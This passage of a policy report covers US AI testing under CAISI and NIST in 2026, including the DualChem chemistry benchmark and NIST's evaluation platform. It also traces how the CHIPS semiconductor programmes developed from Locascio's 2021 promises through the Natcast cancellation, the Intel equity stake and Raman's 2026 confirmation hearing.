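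The White House also took a larger part in testing. On 3 August it said it had finished a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

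ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, a quarter of what Locascio had requested for it in 2024 and about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared the White House might alter or play down findings awkward for technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

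Both could turn out to be right. But outsiders cannot check unpublished results, and much of the value of NIST's facial recognition tests came from publication. Secrecy is easier to defend for some AI tests, since a detailed report on how a model helps with weapons could help someone build one. That risk is a stronger reason to withhold details than to withhold overall scores or the methods behind them.

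### Two new tests in 2026

One result of CAISI's work did become public that autumn. On 28 October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could help make something useful or dangerous. Scale tested about 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use.

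Scale wanted to know how much "uplift" a model gives a novice. Accuracy measures this only indirectly, because a correct answer adds little if the novice could have found it in a textbook. A direct test would compare novices with and without the model. If 10 of 100 novices completed a safe practice task with ordinary internet access, and 25 of another 100 completed it with both internet access and the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Such a trial is slower and more expensive than putting 600 questions to a model, but it comes closer to measuring what a government needs to know.

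NIST's other new project, the AI Technology Evaluation, resembles its facial recognition programme. NIST announced it on 27 July 2026, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described it as a way to grade models on exclusive data. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how it will handle new material.

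*NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a project with four phases. The first has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST is accepting very few other tests and models in this phase, and only a small number in the second, while it works out how to run the evaluations with outside partners.

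## The semiconductor programmes she promised to build

Locascio said in her written answers that semiconductors would be her "top priority" as director. Congress had authorised several chip programmes but had not yet funded any of them, so there was no guarantee that the programmes she promised to build would go ahead.

### Programmes without money

The defence act that ordered the AI framework also allowed the Commerce Department to help pay for chip factories and required it to set up chip research, but Congress still had to appropriate the money. The US Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), which the Senate passed in June 2021, would have done that, but it had not become law when Locascio testified.

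In a written question to Locascio, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell said the department would get $39 billion to ease long-term problems with the chip supply and NIST would get $11 billion for research. NIST was then a $1 billion agency, as Schwarber (2021) noted in *Locascio Nominated to Return to NIST as Director*, so the research money equalled about eleven years of its budget.

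The immediate worry was a shortage of chips for vehicles. Cantwell wrote that PACCAR, a truck maker in her state, had 9,000 unfinished trucks parked in lots waiting for chips, and that the car industry would fall almost 8 million vehicles short that year. Neither she nor Kyrsten Sinema, the other senator who asked about semiconductors, mentioned AI in those questions, nor did Locascio in her replies.

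Two years later, at an October 2023 hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHIPS and Science Implementation and Oversight* (2025), Cantwell said the country had to produce chips to support advances in fields such as AI. *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs* (2025), a status report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, lists AI among the purposes of Taiwan Semiconductor's three subsidised factories in Arizona and Samsung's two in Texas.

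### Her answers to Cantwell and Sinema

Locascio gave the two senators nearly the same answer. She said she would put in place the "people, processes and partnerships" that the programmes needed, and that the programmes would have "measurable deliverables and timelines". She would manage the money with "the highest level of integrity, transparency, and accountability". Cantwell had also asked how she would keep the spending free of political interference. Locascio may have meant her promise of integrity to cover that, but she proposed no specific safeguard.

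All of this depended on Congress providing the money and NIST being "entrusted" with it. The second condition was reasonable, since Sinema had written only that NIST would "likely have a role" in distributing the funds.

She did not give AI the same ranking, but she told Klobuchar that NIST's work on it was "very important" and that she looked forward to strengthening it. The size of the task may explain the difference, because NIST staff were already writing the AI framework, while the chip programmes would need new offices and thousands of funding decisions. The phrase deserves only moderate weight, since Locascio told the House science committee in May 2023 that diversity and inclusion at NIST was also "a No. 1 priority for me".

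Sinema also asked how the spending would make the country less dependent on foreign chips. Locascio replied that it would help raise American production to the level of American demand, which she put at about 30 percent of the world's. By Cantwell's 2023 figures, the United States made 12 percent of the world's chips, down from 30 percent in the 1990s. To match demand, its share would have to rise to two and a half times that level while the market was also growing.

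Even then, a country could make 30 percent of the world's chips and still have to import the kinds its truck makers need. The officials who later ran the programme set narrower goals for each type of chip. One goal was for new groups of American factories to make roughly 20 percent of the world's most advanced chips by 2030.

### Who controlled the money

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, with the same $39 billion for incentives and $11 billion for research. It also allowed up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. The Commerce Department ran the programmes through NIST, so both of Locascio's conditions were met four months after she took office.

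NIST set up two offices. The CHIPS Program Office handled the incentives, which help companies build or modernise factories. The CHIPS Research and Development Office had four programmes:

- the National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would share research facilities;
- a programme on advanced packaging, which means connecting several chips closely so that they work together;
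- a Manufacturing USA institute for semiconductors;
- research on measurement, much of it in NIST's own laboratories.

Locascio formally oversaw both offices and reported to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, but her actual control over them varied a good deal. Congress had told the secretary, not the NIST director, to select the factory projects. When the Senate committee examined the programmes in October 2023, it heard from Raimondo and the head of the National Science Foundation but not from Locascio.

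Her own testimony that May, in the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Budget Proposal* (2024), also suggests that she was somewhat removed from the incentives. Asked about environmental reviews, she said she had talked to the director of the CHIPS Program Office a few days earlier, and passed on his estimate that the reviews would take up about a fifth of his time.

Locascio would have even less control over the technology centre, because a selection committee would choose trustees, who would form a non-profit to run it. She wanted a "successful, independent, purpose-built" centre and said NIST would not necessarily help choose its sites.

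She had the clearest authority over the measurement research, which the law explicitly assigns to the NIST director. Three of the five leaders she announced for the research office came from NIST's laboratories, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy. But by the end of January 2025, measurement had received only $252 million, or 0.6 percent of the $42 billion the two offices had awarded.

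### Checking the promises in 2023 and 2024

At the May 2023 hearing, Max Miller, an Ohio Republican, asked when money would reach the large factories. Locascio could not give him a date. She said NIST had received more than 200 statements of interest, would negotiate each deal separately, and had to "protect taxpayer dollars". She also promised to be as transparent as possible about timelines. Commerce began signing final factory awards in September 2024.

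Companies seeking more than $150 million had to plan for their workers' childcare, a condition that Congress had not written into the law. Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, thought this would raise the cost of factories that were already more expensive to build in America than in Asia. He asked whether the department had commissioned an independent study of the costs and benefits, and Locascio said it had not.

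Zoe Lofgren defended the condition, arguing that people without childcare cannot come to work. She may well have been right, since the industry was short of workers and Locascio expected the programme to create 180,000 jobs. But no study tested her argument against Lucas's, though one could have, and this counts against the accountability Locascio had promised.

In October, Raimondo reported more than 500 statements of interest, over 100 applications or pre-applications and more than 150 staff. She told the Senate Commerce Committee that taxpayers deserved "transparency and accountability", two of the three things Locascio had promised. Ted Cruz, who had voted against the act, supported tax credits for chip makers but objected to direct subsidies. He said subsidies would lead to officials "picking winners and losers" and, at worst, to political interference. He saw the conditions on childcare,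 unions and diverse suppliers as social policy that the administration could not have passed through Congress.

The first of Locascio's three promises concerned people. Commerce OIG's audit *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) found that the agency had hired faster than it planned but had no comprehensive workforce plan. The inspector general wrote that without one, the two offices could not be sure they had matched their staff to the work. CHIPS officials blamed the urgency of the task, a believable explanation since members of Congress were pressing them for speed.

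A company seeking a factory award first sent a statement of interest and then a full application. Officials judged the application's merits, usually agreed non-binding terms with the company, and checked its finances and any security risks before signing. They would then pay in stages as the company reached agreed milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. This came close to the "measurable deliverables and timelines" Locascio had described.

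According to Commerce OIG, the department had signed the following awards under its main factory programme by 31 January 2025, a month after she left.

| Company | Direct funding | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.87 billion | None |
| Taiwan Semiconductor | $6.57 billion | $5 billion |
| Micron | $6.17 billion | None |
| Samsung | $4.75 billion | None |
| Texas Instruments | $1.61 billion | None |
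| GlobalFoundries | $1.59 billion | None |
| 13 other companies | $2.13 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$30.66 billion** | **$5.5 billion** |

Intel had a separate award of up to $3 billion to make secure chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Four companies received 83 percent of the direct funding in the table. Few companies can build the most advanced factories, so some concentration was hard to avoid, but it made the programme depend heavily on how those four performed.

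### The end of Natcast

The Trump administration kept most of the factory awards but dismantled most of the research programme. On 31 March 2025 the President ordered a new Commerce Department office, the Investment Accelerator, to take responsibility for the CHIPS Program Office. This moved the incentives further from the NIST director's control, although auditors still described the CHIPS office as part of NIST in 2026.

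Natcast was the non-profit set up in October 2023 to run the technology centre. The department awarded it $7.4 billion, including $1.1 billion for a packaging facility. Natcast had signed up about 200 member companies and universities and chosen locations for research facilities when the department cancelled the whole award in August 2025. *Semiconductors* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, gives the fullest account of what followed.

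The department's stated reason was that officials had established Natcast in violation of federal law, which made the agreement void. It reached this conclusion after consulting the Justice Department. Federal agencies generally need permission from Congress to create a corporation that acts for them. The argument has some force, because NIST assembled the committee that chose Natcast's trustees, and Natcast existed to do a job that Congress had given to the department. But Congress had also required the centre to operate as a public-private consortium, and a separate non-profit is a natural way to run one.

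In addition to the legal reason, Commerce officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to fit the administration's priorities. They gave similar reasons for ending the Manufacturing USA institute, but did not claim that anyone had broken the law in that case.

Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. The department recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had gone on costs such as leases. GAO estimated that the change also meant losing at least two years of planning. Locascio had wanted the centre to be independent, but it could not survive without money from a single department.

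| Research programme | Awarded by January 2025 | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology centre | $6.36 billion | Award cancelled; the department plans to run the centre itself |
| Advanced packaging | $1.4 billion | Natcast's $1.1 billion cancelled; one of three smaller awards ended, two undecided |
| Manufacturing USA institute | $285 million | Award ended in December 2025 |
| Measurement research | $252 million | 64 of 65 laboratory projects continuing, one finished |

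The department cancelled a total of $7.8 billion in research awards, out of the $11 billion Congress had provided. It had spent about 5 percent of the $11 billion, mostly on the laboratory projects, which most resembled NIST's ordinary research and survived better than the other programmes. Those projects had led to 91 publications and 25 new or proposed standards, counting those still in progress.

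### Shares in Intel

In August 2025 the department also rewrote its agreement with Intel. The government received 9.9 percent of the company, a stake then worth $8.9 billion. In return, it dropped the milestones Intel had not yet reached and agreed to treat each project as complete once Intel had spent enough on eligible costs, which it already had. Intel received its full $7.87 billion and no longer has to report progress on the dropped milestones.

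The department says that taking shares gives taxpayers a better return. NIST gave this reason when it announced seven more stakes in July 2026 (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). The Intel stake supports the argument so far. By 15 July 2026 the government's Intel shares, which it would not have received through an ordinary grant, were worth $44.6 billion, more than all the direct funding the department had awarded to the 49 projects in its factory programme.

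But Congress created the programme to get chips made in America, and a rising share price is weak evidence that Intel will finish a particular factory. The old milestones let the government withhold money if Intel didn't finish it. Losing them is hard to reconcile with Locascio's "measurable deliverables and timelines". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the act, said Congress had never intended the government to take a large stake in Intel or any other major company.

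The Biden administration had also asked some companies to share their gains, though for a different purpose. If a company forecast a profit of $1 billion from a new factory, received a subsidy based on that forecast and then earned $3 billion, it might have to pay back part of the excess. The Commerce Department called this upside sharing, and it gave companies a reason to forecast honestly when they applied. The department had negotiated such terms for 27 of the 40 projects it had funded by July 2025, and has since removed them from two.

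### What senators asked Raman

Both parties raised these changes at Arvind Raman's confirmation hearing on 5 March 2026. Cruz, who had warned about subsidies in 2023, asked whether equity deals tie up taxpayers' money with no guaranteed return. He also asked whether the government might be pressured to spend more to cover losses at companies it partly owned. Zhang reported that Raman answered that he was not in the role and did not know the details.

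Cantwell asked about a notice inviting research proposals, which the department had issued in September 2025 to replace much of the old programme. The notice may require applicants to give the government shares, licences to their inventions, royalties or part of their revenue. A small company might accept such terms to get started, while one with other investors might not apply. Raman did not know its specifics either, and Cantwell told him to read about it and send an answer.

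She then asked him to commit to a full accounting of how NIST would meet the act's goals. Raman said that chips would be a high priority and that he would work with Congress to use its resources effectively, but he did not promise the accounting. Locascio had promised transparency in 2021, but that was an easier promise to make because there was not yet any money to account for.

Locascio had also told Cantwell that she would support the Manufacturing Extension Partnership's work on supply chains. By 2026 Cantwell was complaining that NIST had been withholding money from the partnership's centres since the previous April. Raman said he would restore the money once the findings of an inspector general's investigation were resolved.

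### The programmes in late 2026

The Senate confirmed Raman on 18 May, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). By 15 July the factory programme had awarded $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies. Its newer projects include mining, metal refining and magnets as well as chips. Companies had met every milestone due by April, and the department had paid out $13.1 billion. About 60 percent of that went to Intel, whose milestones no longer applied.

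The department has started awarding research money again, mostly to individual companies. By June 2026 it had made three new awards worth $900 million, including $500 million for SandboxAQ to use AI to develop materials for chip making. In September it signed final awards worth up to $775 million with five companies, including $375 million for GlobalFoundries, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*. In October it offered up to $389 million for chips used in energy supply, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026). The latest final award, of up to $38 million, went to the quantum computing company Diraq on 24 November, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

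Awards like these may produce useful technology, but they do not replace a centre where many companies share equipment and train workers. The department's new charter for the technology centre, published in April 2026, names the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation as members, but in May officials told GAO that they had not yet spoken to any of them. GAO asked for detailed plans for the centre, the packaging programme and a lapsed industry advisory committee. It addressed its recommendations to the secretary and the head of the research office, not to the NIST director. The department agreed to all three recommendations, and GAO wants them carried out by August 2027.
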